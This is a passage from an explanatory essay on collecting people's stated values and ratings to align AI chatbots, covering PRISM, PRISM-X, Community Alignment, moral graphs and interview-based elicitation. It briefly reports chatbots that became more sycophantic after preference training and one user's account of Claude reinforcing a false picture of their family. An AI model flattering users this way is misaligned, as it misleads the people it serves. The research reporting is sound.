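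This approach requires both stated values and choices from the same person, which PRISM has but most preference datasets lack. It also relies on the person's explanation, which she may make up afterwards, as the shoppers with the identical stockings did. Developers can't question every user whose choices and statements conflict, so they still need a default. Choices are a sensible default for qualities such as length and layout, which users can judge at once. For advice whose benefits come later, what people say they want when calm is probably a safer default.

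## Datasets that record both stated values and ratings

A researcher looking for conflicts like the mother's could start with PRISM, the source of the written instructions that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes a survey that asked 1,500 people born in 75 countries what they want from AI. The same people then talked to language models and rated the answers.

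PRISM recruited participants through Prolific, a website for online studies, in November and December 2023, and paid them £9 an hour for about 70 minutes' work. It matched the British and American samples roughly to census figures for age, gender and ethnicity, and ran smaller studies in 33 other countries. All the participants speak English, and the sample leans towards white, Western and educated people.

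### One person's record

In Kirk and colleagues' study, participants first said how often they used language models and wrote instructions to an AI, which the researchers compare to a constitution. Participants then described their own values in another two to five sentences and used sliders to rate how important eight attributes of an AI were to them, such as being factual or safe.

She then has six conversations. Two can be about anything, two should be about something that matters to her, and two should be about something that divides people in her community. In each, she writes an opening message, and up to four of the 21 models reply. She places each reply on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers store as a score from 1 to 100 without showing her the number. The model with the highest score continues the conversation, and at each later turn she scores two alternative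 replies from it.

Afterwards she rates how well the best opening reply did on seven of the attributes and how much each attribute mattered in her choice. She then comments on the whole conversation. The table shows what part of her record might look like.

| Part of the record | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Instructions to an AI | Stick to the facts and say when you are unsure. Don't preach. |
| Own values | Family comes first. I try to be there for people who need me. |
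| Importance in the survey | Factual 93, safe 88, reflects my values 50 |
| Opening message | Is it wrong to keep asking my mother to accept a camera? |
| Scores for the four replies | 84, 71, 40, 15 |
| How well the best reply did | Factual 70, safe 90, reflects my values 86 |
| Why she chose it | Factual 55, safe 60, reflects my values 91 |
| Comment | It understood why I worry. It could have been shorter. |

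The real dataset has 8,011 conversations and 68,371 scored replies, each linked to an anonymous participant number. The daughter's four scores give six ordinary preference labels, one for each pair of replies, and also show that she only slightly preferred the best reply to the next one and strongly preferred it to the worst. Kirk and colleagues gave no guidelines on what makes a reply good, so the scores reflect people's own opinions. They acknowledge that scoring replies takes more effort than choosing between them, and that one person's 84 may not mean the same as another's.

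In the survey, she was lukewarm about whether an AI should reflect her values, but the main reason she gave for choosing a reply was that it reflected them.

### How survey answers compare with ratings

In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) re-analysed PRISM and found that participants rated the importance of reflecting their values at 54 out of 100 on average in the survey, but at 67 as a reason for choosing a reply. The average for being factual fell from 89 to 79. Part of the rise for values may come from missing answers. Participants could mark an attribute as not applicable, and they did so for values in 21% of the conversations with no set topic, so the average draws more heavily on conversations in which values were at stake.

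Kirk and colleagues averaged each participant's ratings across conversations and found that they correlated weakly with the same person's survey answers. The two sets of ratings that people gave after each conversation correlated much more strongly with each other. For example, people who thought a reply was well written usually said that was why they had chosen it. Safety was the exception, since people could find a reply safe without choosing it for that reason.

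The researchers suggest several explanations for the weak link between survey answers and ratings. People may find it hard to say what they want in general, or may say what they think researchers want to hear. Perhaps none of the replies met the standard a participant had in mind. The conversation may not have raised the issue, as when someone who cares about safety asks for a recipe. Or the study may have changed people's priorities, for example by making someone who cares about safety curious to talk to a provocative model. Only the first explanation casts doubt on the survey answers. Under the others, people may have meant what they wrote but had no chance or reason to act on it.

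There may also be a statistical reason. The average importance scores for factual, well-written and helpful answers were between 86 and 90, so most people's scores were bunched near the top of the scale. Scores that vary so little can't predict much about individuals.

Chen and colleagues tested whether people's stated priorities were linked to the scores they gave. They first used features of the text as stand-ins for the attributes, such as the number of cautionary phrases for safety, and the number of figures and capitalised words for being factual. People who gave an attribute higher priority did not, on average, favour replies with more of its features any more than other people did. The researchers then used other participants' opinions of the model that had written each reply instead, and found that people who ranked an attribute highly gave better scores to models that others considered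 strong on it.

So the first result came at least partly from poor stand-ins. Replies with more cautionary phrases, for instance, did not strike participants as safer. The first result alone might have led a researcher to conclude that people don't mean what they say. The link between stated priorities and ratings was small, though. Raising someone's priority for an attribute by one standard deviation increased the reward for it by about 0.9 points on the 100-point scale. The comparison is also imperfect because models that did well on one attribute usually did well on all of them.

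Length had a much larger effect. A reply that was one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher, even though the PRISM team had told the models to keep to 50 words to limit the effect of length. The survey had no slider for length, but some participants mentioned it in their comments. Those who had asked for shorter replies in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. The daughter's remark that the reply could have been shorter may therefore predict how she will score a long reply better than any of her sliders.

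Chen and colleagues also tested whether information about a person helps predict which of two replies that person will score higher. A model that used the text of the replies, their positions on the screen and the names of the models that wrote them was right 65.8% of the time. The table shows the results of adding more information.

| What the researchers added | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
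|---|---|
| Age, gender and other background, with experience of AI | −0.55 |
| Survey importance, combined with features of the text | −0.23 |
| Personal weights learned from the same person's other ratings | −0.02 |
| Survey importance, combined with others' opinions of the model | +0.02 |
| The person's written wishes for an AI | +0.06 |
| The person's comments on other conversations | +0.13 |
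| A better statistical model, with no personal information | +1.11 |

Comments were the only personal information that produced a clear gain, and that gain might not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. People's past ratings helped no more than their survey answers. Personal information seems to have helped so little because there were few conversations per person, typically six. The study found good evidence that people differ consistently in how much they like long replies. But when the researchers split each person's conversations in half and estimated the person's tastes from each half, the two estimates were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.02 across all the features.

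Two smaller tests support the same conclusion. According to *Drift* (2025), GPT-4-turbo predicted PRISM participants' preferences with about 57% accuracy from their self-descriptions and stated preferences. *LiteraryTaste* (Chen et al., 2025) recorded 60 readers' stated tastes and each reader's choices in 100 pairs of creative texts. The stated tastes were of limited use for modelling the choices.

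### Two years later

Hannah Rose Kirk, who led the work on PRISM, later invited its participants back. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a September 2025 experiment with 530 of them, from 52 countries. Of these participants, the share who used language models daily rose from 5% in 2023 to 32% in 2025, and the share who had never used one fell from 19% to 2%.

Kirk and colleagues showed returning participants the instructions each had written in 2023. 92% agreed or strongly agreed that these still reflected their preferences, but 47% edited the text when given the chance. The edits averaged 121 characters, or about 20 words, which the researchers call small, but the typical instructions were only 40 words long. People may also be inclined to agree with their own words, and those who returned may have steadier views than those who didn't. The result is good evidence that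 the instructions weren't arbitrary, but weaker evidence that they were complete.

The main experiment compared four chatbots built on Llama, a family of open models from Meta:

- the base version had no extra training
- the pooled version learned from all the PRISM participants' ratings through direct preference optimisation (DPO)
- the personal version learned from the same ratings, but also learned a short code for each participant that adjusted its answers to that person
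- the prompted version had no extra training but received a written description of the user.

Each participant held four conversations, talking to all four chatbots side by side without knowing which was which. One conversation was about emotional wellbeing, a subject the original study did not ask for. Participants picked the best opening reply, then continued for at least two minutes. Afterwards, they ranked the chatbots, scored them from 0 to 100 and said how much they would pay for a weekly subscription to each. The team also ran the experiment with language models simulating the participants, but the table gives only the real people's answers.

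| Version | Picked after the opening reply | Score compared with base | Weekly price compared with base | Average length of opening reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 | 355 characters |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 | 355 characters |
| Base | 22.0% | – | – | 306 characters |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 | 262 characters |

Ratings from 2023 therefore produced chatbots that the same people preferred two years later, in new conversations, which strongly supports using ratings as training data. Tailoring the chatbot to each person added much less. The personal version scored 1.5 points higher than the pooled one, and the two did not differ significantly in how often people ranked them first. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people share many preferences. They also point out that a pooled model can learn which answers suit which kinds of message, so it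 may already be partly personal if people keep writing about the same topics in the same style.

Some of the improvement came from longer replies. Each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds of a reply being picked by 1.57. Adjusting for length greatly reduced the pooled version's advantage, but the personal version was still significantly better than the base.

Training also changed how the chatbots treated people. GPT-5.4 scored every conversation for several traits on a scale from 1 to 10. The two trained versions scored 0.5 points higher for sycophancy, 0.5 higher for specificity and 0.6 higher for relationship-seeking, which means acting like a friend instead of a tool. Participants preferred conversations with more of each trait, even after the researchers adjusted for length. Each additional point of specificity was associated with a preference score 4.9 points higher, compared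 with 2.3 for sycophancy and 1.1 for relationship-seeking.

Yang and colleagues found that preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine tests, so the effect probably depends on the data and on how researchers measure it. In PRISM-X, the ratings seem to have contributed to sycophancy. Kirk and colleagues worry about how traits like sycophancy affect people over months or years, but their experiment was too short to show this.

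Each participant's explicit judgments were mostly consistent. In 72% of cases, the chatbot they scored highest was also the one they would pay most for. The researchers also recorded which chatbot people wrote to first after seeing the opening replies, and how much they wrote to each. These behaviours matched the explicit judgments only about 30% to 39% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance with four chatbots. Kirk and colleagues take this as a reason not to rely on self-reports alone. But the behaviour is also hard to interpret, since someone might write more to a chatbot because it had misunderstood them.

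### Why the prompted version is a poor test of stated values

The prompted version did worse than a chatbot that had no information about the user. The experiment did not test whether people's statements about what they want are useless or harmful.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of two kinds of description. One contained only demographic facts, such as age, gender and employment. The other added a summary that GPT-4o had written from the person's background, written preferences, past conversations and ratings. The demographic description contained no stated values and the summary mixed them with past choices, so no participant talked to a chatbot that had received only their own instructions.

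The two kinds also seem to have performed differently, with an average score of 52 for demographic facts and 59 for summaries, although Kirk and colleagues describe the differences between the prompting conditions as minimal and mostly report them together. The personal version averaged 65, 5.8 points above the base, so the base must have averaged about 59 too. On these figures, the summaries did roughly as well as no description, and the demographic facts account for the poor combined result.

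Reply length also complicates the comparison. The prompted version wrote the shortest replies, and after the researchers adjusted for length, it no longer ranked significantly below the base. They also caution that they used fairly small models and did not try to optimise the prompts.

Researchers could run a cleaner test with the instructions already in PRISM. They would give one model a participant's own instructions, word for word, and give an identical model a stranger's. They would keep the replies equally long and ask the participant to compare them blind. If participants usually preferred the replies written under their own instructions, that would show that the instructions contain useful information about the individual.

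### Reasons attached to choices

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, collected a larger dataset called Community Alignment. Participants in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India chose the best of four replies and explained 44% of their choices. These explanations give reasons for particular choices rather than general statements of values.

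| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Median conversations per person | 6 | 26 |
| People judging each opening message | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 messages |
| What people put into words | Values, instructions and a comment on each conversation | Reasons for individual choices |

Disagreement is easier to study when people rate replies to the same message. Each PRISM participant wrote their own messages, so if the daughter and another person gave different scores, they were probably rating replies to different questions. In Community Alignment, ten people can judge the same four replies. A researcher could see that Asha, Ben and Carla all picked the refusal and read their different reasons for picking it.

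The Community Alignment paper also identifies a problem that affects how to interpret PRISM. The researchers asked 15,000 people in the five countries to choose between replies selected to express different values, such as secular versus traditional values, or self-expression versus security. People's choices varied widely within every country. But when 21 language models answered the same messages in English, nearly all their replies leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and matched the preferences of only 41% of people. In 60% to 80% of cases, four replies from the same model included no traditional reply, or none that put security first.

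Zhang, Milli and colleagues give the example of a grieving user who would like a reply that mentions faith. If all the replies are secular, this person has to give the top score to a secular one. A researcher might see a conflict between that choice and the person's stated religion, even though none of the replies reflected their religion. This supports one explanation for PRISM's weak correlations, that none of the replies met the participant's standard.

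This is why the team had a single model write all four replies for Community Alignment. In tests, the method raised the share of sets with at least one traditional reply from 15% to 60%. The researchers also tried to train models towards particular values using PRISM's messages. With PRISM's original replies, the fine-tuned models did little better than the untrained ones. With the more varied replies, the fine-tuned models won roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons. The experiment shows that more varied replies make values easier to learn. It doesn't show that people would like the resulting models, because a language model chose the preferred replies and judged the results.

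### Training on a values questionnaire

Researchers can also train a model on people's stated values without collecting ratings from them. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) used a questionnaire based on the 19 basic values distinguished by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. It has 57 short descriptions of people, and respondents rate how similar each one is to them. A nationally representative sample of 959 Americans filled it in, and the researchers used 152 profiles that differed as much as possible.

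Their system uses only two values from the user's profile for each message. A language model first scores each value's relevance to the message as 0, 0.5 or 1. The system multiplies this score by how far the value lies above or below the user's own average, then picks the two values with the highest results.

Suppose the mother's questionnaire puts independence 0.8 above her average, caring for people close to her 1.0 above it and personal safety 0.2 below it. The language model gives independence and safety a relevance of 1 in the camera quarrel, and caring 0.5. Multiplying each score by its relevance gives 0.8 for independence, 0.5 for caring and −0.2 for safety. The chatbot would therefore emphasise independence and caring. It would also play down safety, because its instructions are to give less weight to relevant values that matter less to the user. That could be poor advice if she had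 fallen last month, but the questionnaire would not record the fall.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested several ways of using the profiles on invented dilemmas. For each answer, they correlated the order of the values it expressed with the order in the user's profile, where 1 is a perfect match. The ordinary model scored 0.13, and adding demographic facts made no difference. Describing the full profile raised the correlation to 0.29, and describing only the selected values raised it to 0.37. The best result, 0.52, came from combining the selected values with small add-ons to the model, one for each value, trained with DPO.

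These figures show that stated values can change a chatbot's answers, and that it helps to select the relevant ones. They also suggest that the demographic prompts in PRISM-X were a poor substitute for stated values. But the experiment does not show that the answers were better for the people whose profiles the team used, because those people never judged them. Language models wrote the training answers, and another language model measured which values the test answers expressed.

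In a separate check, 51 people read answers from the ordinary model and from the version that received only the selected values. On a scale from 1 to 6, they rated the presence of those values at 4.44 for the ordinary answers and 4.62 for the adjusted ones, so they could only just detect the change. The best-performing method also reduced the quality of the reasoning. A language model's ratings fell from 4.0 to 3.4 out of 5, while human readers' ratings fell from 4.1 to 3.9.

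The benefits were uneven too. The system had most trouble matching people who put power, status or achievement first, perhaps because developers had already trained the underlying model to be considerate and cautious. Poole and Jahanbakhsh also warn that answers tuned to a person's values are likely to persuade that person more, which would help anyone who wanted to manipulate them.

### Using the two kinds of record together

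With both kinds of record, researchers can use one source to find errors in the other. *AI and My Values* (2026) describes a study in which participants compared two charts of their own values without knowing where each had come from. One came from a questionnaire, and a language model had inferred the other from their casual conversations with a chatbot. Three quarters thought the questionnaire chart was more accurate, and a quarter preferred the inferred one. Some participants realised that they had misread questions in the questionnaire. Others pointed out that their conversations had covered only a small part of their lives.

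Paired records also let researchers study particular conflicts between stated values and ratings. For example, a researcher could check whether the PRISM participants who asked for truthfulness gave higher scores to replies that flattered them. If they did, training a model only on their scores would go against their written instructions. If only the other participants rewarded flattery, a developer could offer a franker chatbot to the people who had asked for one.

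Personalisation is the most obvious commercial use, but the gains so far are small. More conversations from each person might help, and Community Alignment has about four times as many per person as PRISM. People also seem to like the idea of telling a chatbot what they want. In PRISM-X, participants' average acceptability rating was 74 out of 100 for methods that learn from explicit ratings or statements, and 53 for methods that infer preferences from data such as chat history or background.

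These records do not replace the follow-up questions in an interview. The daughter rated "reflects my values" 50 in the survey and 91 as a reason for her choice. She may have thought of politics when she read the survey and of her family when she read the reply. She may have changed her mind, or she may have liked being told she was right to worry. Her record fits all three explanations, but an interviewer could ask her which is true. The interviewer could also ask whether a chatbot should take her mother's side when her mother is the one asking.

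A statement of two to five sentences also leaves out most of the conditions and most of the other people involved. The daughter asks an AI not to preach, but she doesn't say whether it may point out that her mother has a right to refuse. The record describes her mother only from the daughter's point of view and doesn't mention the new friend. By comparison, researchers in the plaza study spent about 20 minutes asking each person about a single camera.

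A dataset like PRISM could help researchers decide whom to interview. They could look for the people whose stated values and ratings conflict most, show them the conflict, and ask them to explain it. PRISM-X shows that following up with participants is practical, since more than a third of the original participants came back after two years.

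## Interviews conducted by a language model

An interviewer could probably find out in a few minutes what the daughter meant by her two scores. But PRISM had 1,500 participants and a popular chatbot has millions of users, far more than any research team could interview. A language model can ask them all follow-up questions at once. Developers then need a way to turn the answers into training data.

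Klingefjord and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a language model interview people to build a map of values, which records which values people consider wiser in which situations. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, use each person's conversation with a language model to make a reward model for that person alone. Anthropic has interviewed far more people than either team, mostly to learn about their hopes and worries.

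### From an opinion to a values card

Moral Graph Elicitation, a method devised by Klingefjord and colleagues, starts with a message to a chatbot that people disagree about how to answer. In the trial, participants chose one of three messages: a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do, a parent asks how to get a 10-year-old off his computer and onto his homework, or someone asks what weapons the 6 January rioters used. Each participant said what the chatbot should consider in its reply, and an interviewer built on GPT-4 continued the interview from that answer.

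Many people first answer with a slogan or a rule. The interviewer usually asks what they pay attention to when they make such choices. If someone offers a rule, it can ask what good thing the rule protects. If that doesn't help, it can ask about a time when they lived by the value, or about someone they admire for it.

The questions are about attention because Klingefjord and colleagues, following the philosopher Charles Taylor, define values as criteria that people use in choosing and that aren't merely a means to something else. Suppose you are picking a restaurant where you can reconnect with an old friend. It needs to be open, and you want the two of you to be able to talk intimately there. Only the second criterion shows something you care about. The interviewer checks the person's criteria this way, and another prompt turns those that pass into a values card with a title, a short summary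 and a list of things to pay attention to.

Suppose the camera quarrel were a fourth message, and Asha answered that the woman should just say no because it is her home. After a few questions, Asha's card might be called "Her own front door" and list signs that the woman has already made up her mind, pressure that makes her doubt herself, and ways of refusing that she would be comfortable repeating. A rater could check a reply against this list more easily than against the word "independence". Klingefjord and colleagues similarly split honesty into three cards, one each for matching claims to the evidence, wording that people could misread, and speaking in a way that feels true to oneself.

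Before showing Asha her card, the system compares it with cards from earlier participants. If a language model judges that one of them expresses the same value, Asha sees that card instead and says how well it represents her. Otherwise, the system adds her card to the collection.

### Judging which value is wiser

A collection of cards doesn't determine what a chatbot should do when two of them conflict. Klingefjord and colleagues ask which of two values is wiser in a particular context, rather than holding a simple vote, which would favour average opinions over what some people have learned from experience. They define value A as wiser than value B if a person who learned to choose by A would no longer need B. This could be because A clarifies what was important about B or balances B with something else that matters.

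Few people could apply that definition to the two cards alone, so GPT-4 writes a short story about a fictional person who moves from one value to the other. In the camera quarrel, the story might follow an adviser who used to help parents refuse immediately, but now first asks what the children are afraid of, because refusals that ignored the fear only led to more pressure. Each participant reads three stories and says whether the person in each became wiser, with "not sure" as an option. If most people say yes, the system draws an arrow from the first card to the second and labels it with the context. The cards and arrows form the moral graph.

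The researchers then find the best card for each context with PageRank, the algorithm that Google first used to rank web pages. In a common version, a card's score is 0.15 plus 85% of the score of each card that points to it. If a card has several outgoing arrows, that 85% is divided among them. The table applies this to four invented cards.

| Card | Cards that point to it | Score |
|---|---|---|
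| Refuse firmly | None | 0.15 |
| Avoid a quarrel | None | 0.15 |
| Let her decide | Refuse firmly, Avoid a quarrel | 0.41 |
| Let her decide once she knows what they fear | Let her decide | 0.49 |

The last card scores highest even though only one arrow points to it and two point to the runner-up, because that one arrow comes from a card that people already consider an improvement on others. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to filling an unusual job by asking everyone to name the best person they know and following up the referrals, instead of holding a worldwide vote on the candidates.

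The weakness is that a single arrow in the graph can decide the result. GPT-4 also chooses which stories to write and which way the person in each story changes, so a participant who thinks the change should go the other way can only answer no. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the graph and that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. They suggest replacing the invented stories with real ones from users' conversations.

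They described two ways to train a model on the graph but left the training to later work. In one, raters or a language model would score replies by how well they follow the winning card for the context. In the other, a model would write a reply based on each value, and developers would treat the reply based on the wiser value as the preferred one. Both methods would turn the interviews into ordinary ratings or preference labels, except that anyone could look up the card behind each one.

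### Five hundred Americans

Klingefjord and colleagues tried the process on 500 people representative of the United States in age, sex and politics. It took a median of 15 minutes, and 97% of participants ended up with a card. The resulting graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. Afterwards, 89.1% said they felt well represented and 89% thought the graph was fair. About 70% said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75% said they had gained respect for the other participants.

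The researchers also ran two comparison groups of 300 people each on Pol.is, a website where people vote on one another's short statements. Moral Graph Elicitation got higher ratings on all the relevant questions, so its ratings can't just reflect politeness towards researchers. But its participants also answered questions about their own lives, which people may enjoy however the answers are used.

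High ratings don't show that a card accurately records what a person values. Klingefjord and colleagues report that 95% of participants felt well represented by their card after the system merged duplicates, though in many cases that card came from someone else's interview. The matching may be very good, or people may readily accept any well-written card that sounds like them. A second result is similarly ambiguous. Participants who read a mixture of cards judged 38.2% of those from their own scenario to be wise for that scenario, and 38.3% of those from the other two. The researchers conclude that the values carry over to new situations, but very general cards would produce the same figures. Showing some people a deliberately mismatched card would help distinguish between these explanations.

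The researchers also describe the 89% in two ways. According to the main text, participants saw their own value placed between one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise, and said whether this position was fair. An appendix calls the 89% the share of people with a losing value who endorsed the winning value over their own. The second claim is much stronger, since people can accept the result of a fair election without coming to prefer the winner. Neither version tests how a model trained on the graph would behave.

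Asked about abortion, one participant wrote that the girl should do what Jesus would want and that abortion is murder. The resulting card joined a religious branch of the graph, where the winning card was "Faith-anchored personal growth". Under that card, the chatbot should consider the girl's own relationship with her faith and the importance of her conscience. Klingefjord and colleagues see this as progress from a slogan to the value behind it. But the participant claimed that abortion is wrong for anyone, while the winning card leaves the decision to the girl. A values card lists what to pay attention to when making a choice, so it has no obvious place for the view that nobody should make a particular choice.

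The ratings give some evidence against this worry. People whose first answers a language model judged highly ideological were as likely as others to say that the values they submitted and voted for expressed what they cared about. They may have been glad that the interview went beyond slogans, or they may have agreed with everything on the card without noticing what it left out.

Klingefjord and colleagues also hoped the graph would bring out the views of people with relevant experience. They identified 60 conversations in which a participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The most common value among these was "Informed Autonomy", which rose to the top of the PageRank results as more people took part but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. This is encouraging, but it concerns a single value that came up in only 22% of the 60 conversations, or about 13. The others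 produced 19 different values.

### A reward model from one person's conversation

Blair and colleagues' system, Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment, builds a separate reward model for each person rather than trying to reconcile their values. They first tested it on the meaning of "respectful". Participants watched a simulated farm, a small grid divided into four orchards, each with a different owner. One owner, a blue agent, moved around collecting apples, and participants judged whether it behaved respectfully.

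The process has five steps:

1. The system sorts recordings of the agent into groups of similar ones and shows the participant a typical recording from each group. The participant says whether the agent was respectful and why.
2. A language model reads these explanations, guesses which features the person is relying on and suggests others. If someone has only mentioned trespassing, for example, it might ask whether clearing up rubbish before picking apples matters too.
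3. The participant explains why each feature does or doesn't matter, and can revise the earlier answers.
4. The model predicts the person's verdict on new recordings and asks about the one it is least sure of. Its uncertainty is 1 minus the difference between the probabilities it gives to "respectful" and "disrespectful". Probabilities of 90% and 10% give 0.2, while 55% and 45% give 0.9, so it would ask about the second recording.
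5. From then on, the language model judges each new recording with the whole conversation in front of it. This is the finished reward model.

In 2022, Kwon and colleagues had already proposed using a language model as a reward function. In their method, people pick examples of the behaviour they want and explain them to the model. Blair and colleagues adapted this method as a baseline that chose examples in the same way as their own system but left out the suggestions and the discussion of them.

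The researchers also trained small neural networks on labels alone, one on each participant's labels and one on everyone's combined. In the farm study, accuracy gives equal weight to respectful and disrespectful behaviour, so guessing scores 50%. A second study used dilemmas from the Moral Machine, in which a self-driving car must either stay on course or swerve, and each choice puts different people or animals at risk.

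| | Farm | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 21 | 9 |
| Agreement between participants (kappa) | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Accuracy with reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Accuracy with explanations but no reflection | 59% | 53% |
| Personal network, 30 labels | 59% | 79% |
| Shared network, 30 labels per person | 48% | 77% |

Reflection helped more than explanations alone in both studies, although the second result, with nine people, is only borderline significant. On the farm, the dialogue also did better than labels. Participants used 12 features to judge respect, and only two used exactly the same set. The shared network did no better than guessing, apparently because participants' labels contradicted each other.

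In the driving study, 30 labels produced a more accurate model than the dialogue and took less than half as long. Participants took about 18 minutes on average to complete the dialogue and 12 minutes to label 50 dilemmas, so 30 labels would have taken about seven minutes. However, the networks had an advantage because they received each dilemma as a list of 26 numbers. Personal networks that worked from pictures reached only 67% accuracy. On the farm, the dialogue took 16 minutes and 30 labels would have taken about eight, but the dialogue's model was nine points more accurate.

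Blair and colleagues conclude that dialogue is most useful when people disagree and examples are scarce. This fits their results, but two small studies at one university, with no participant over 39, can't establish a general rule. Both studies used GPT-3.5, a weak model by 2026 standards, and a stronger one might do better with or without the dialogue. Neither study involved judging a chatbot's answers.

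The gain from reflection is also hard to interpret. In interviews afterwards, several people said that the system's suggestions had made them reconsider what respect means. Five of the 21 farm participants changed or rethought their definitions because of the alternatives it offered. Blair and colleagues treat this as a benefit, since they think people form preferences about unfamiliar things by reflecting on them. But participants labelled the test recordings after the dialogue. If the model suggested a feature and a participant then began to use it, the model would predict that participant's labels better without having learned anything about their earlier view.

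Researchers could check this by collecting some labels both before and after the dialogue. They could also randomly assign people different suggestions. If people's definitions of respect tended to follow the suggestions they got, the reward models would partly reflect the interviewer's ideas.

### Anthropic's interviews

Anthropic built its interviewer for research, not as a step in training. Anthropic (2025) first tested it on 1,250 professionals, including 125 scientists and 125 people in creative jobs. Claude drafts an interview plan from the researchers' goals, and the researchers edit it. Claude then holds a written conversation of 10 to 15 minutes with each person. Researchers and Claude analyse the transcripts together, and a separate AI tool identifies common themes and counts how many people raised each one.

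Nearly 98% of participants rated their satisfaction with the interview at 5 or more out of 7, and 97% gave at least a 5 for how well the conversation had captured their thoughts. But their accounts did not match other evidence about how people use AI. In the interviews, 65% described AI's main role in their work as collaborating with them and 35% as doing tasks for them. In Anthropic's analysis of actual conversations with Claude, 47% were collaborative and 49% had Claude do the task. These were different groups of people, and some may edit Claude's work after the chat ends, so the gap doesn't prove that anyone misdescribed their habits. Still, someone could feel that an interview had captured their thoughts well even if those thoughts were inaccurate.

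The next study, Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (March 2026), was much larger. It covers interviews with 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages, all held during one week in December 2025. The interviewer asked users what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand, whether AI had ever taken a step towards that, and whether it could develop in ways that went against their vision or values. Claude then sorted the answers, assigning each person one main wish and any number of concerns.

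Many people began by talking about productivity, then mentioned something else when the interviewer followed up by asking what it would make possible. One office worker in Colombia said that being more efficient had left time to cook with their mother. Anthropic treated the later answer as the real wish and put 11% of people in a category for wanting more free time. It may be right, but asking people for the hope behind an answer also encourages them to name something more admirable than productivity. Someone who simply enjoys doing their job well might feel that this answer isn't deep enough.

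The interviews also showed conflicts within a person, which a single preference label can't record. People who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely as others to worry about becoming dependent on it.

How many people share a worry depends heavily on whom researchers ask and how. Anthropic (2026) also commissioned an ordinary online survey of the American public from the polling company YouGov. The table compares the three studies' findings about jobs.

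| | Professionals | Claude users | American public |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,250 | 80,508 | 51,993 |
| Method | Interview by Claude | Interview by Claude | YouGov questionnaire |
| Source of participants | Crowdwork websites | Claude accounts | YouGov panel, weighted to match the census |
| Concern about work | 55% of the general workforce group were anxious about AI's effect on their future | 22% raised jobs or the economy | 64% were worried about job loss |

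Claude users had to bring up jobs themselves, while the survey gave people a list of 20 possible harms and counted anyone who was at least somewhat worried. The samples differ too. In the survey, 54% of those who used AI at work every day worried about job loss, and 70% of those who never used it did. Interviewing only Claude users therefore probably understates the public's concern, however many of them take part.

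Anthropic says that insights from the interviews "help shape how we build Claude". Its account of the 81,000 interviews says they reinforced work already under way and raised new questions, such as whether Claude improves people's wellbeing over time. The account doesn't name any change to Claude's behaviour that resulted from the interviews. They may well have influenced Anthropic's researchers, but an outsider can't trace that influence as they could trace the influence of a preference label or a values card.

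### Machine and human interviewers

None of these researchers randomly assigned people to a human or a machine interviewer, so their results can't show which learns more. Blair and colleagues came closest to a controlled test, but they used a machine interviewer in both conditions and varied what it asked. Their comparison suggests that discussing people's reasons with them gives a better record than just collecting the reasons, which agrees with the VSD practice of asking "Why?" more than once.

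How deep an interview goes depends partly on what the interviewer is free to do. The plaza interviews took about 20 minutes, not much longer than Anthropic's, and both combined set questions with follow-ups. A machine can interview people in dozens of languages without getting tired or skipping a question. But Anthropic's interviewer works only in text, and the company warns it may miss emotional cues in tone of voice or facial expression. If the mother said "I suppose they mean well", a person in the room could tell whether she was being fair or sarcastic. A human researcher who kept hearing about new friends might add a question about them to the remaining interviews. An automated interviewer working from a fixed plan would not do this unless somebody read the transcripts in time to change the plan.

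People may tell a machine things that they would hide from a person. In Anthropic's large study, many users said they liked talking to AI because it doesn't judge them. One graduate student said they had told Claude things they couldn't tell their partner, and that it felt like an emotional affair. The mother might also find it easier to tell a machine that she enjoys flattery. However, some people might have told a sympathetic stranger the same things.

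Respondents also had reasons to hold back, since Claude was asking about AI on behalf of the company that sells Claude and had told them beforehand that their answers might be published without their names. Even so, some were blunt. About 11% worried that AI is too agreeable, and one American said that Claude had reinforced a false picture of problems in their family and should have been more critical. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its first study that people may answer an AI differently from a human.

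Human interviewers and language models can both ask leading questions, but a model's bias can influence every interview. If a human interviewer tends to nod when people mention privacy, only the people that interviewer meets are affected. If a language model has a similar tendency, adding another 10,000 people won't average it out. But researchers can test a model's script by randomly giving people different versions, and can fix the faults they find. The order of questions would be an easy place to start. Anthropic asked about hopes before concerns and accepts that this may have led people to dwell on the positive.

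The larger risk is that the model rewrites people's views in its own terms. It can do this by suggesting an idea during the interview, as on the farm, by summarising a view so that its point is lost, as may have happened with the abortion answer, or by how it sorts the transcripts afterwards. Human researchers do all of this too, and the plaza team admitted that their theories had influenced how they coded ambiguous answers. But participants may accept a model's fluent paraphrase when they would have disputed a researcher's clumsy one. Letting them edit the summary helps only if they notice what is missing.

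Suppose the interviewer asks the retired woman about the camera and writes a card called "Dignity in later life", with a line about respecting her choices. She would probably say the card represents her well. But a chatbot couldn't learn from it that she is willing to let her family know someone is visiting, but not who. Keeping her own words next to the card would preserve that detail.

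## From public discussion to written rules

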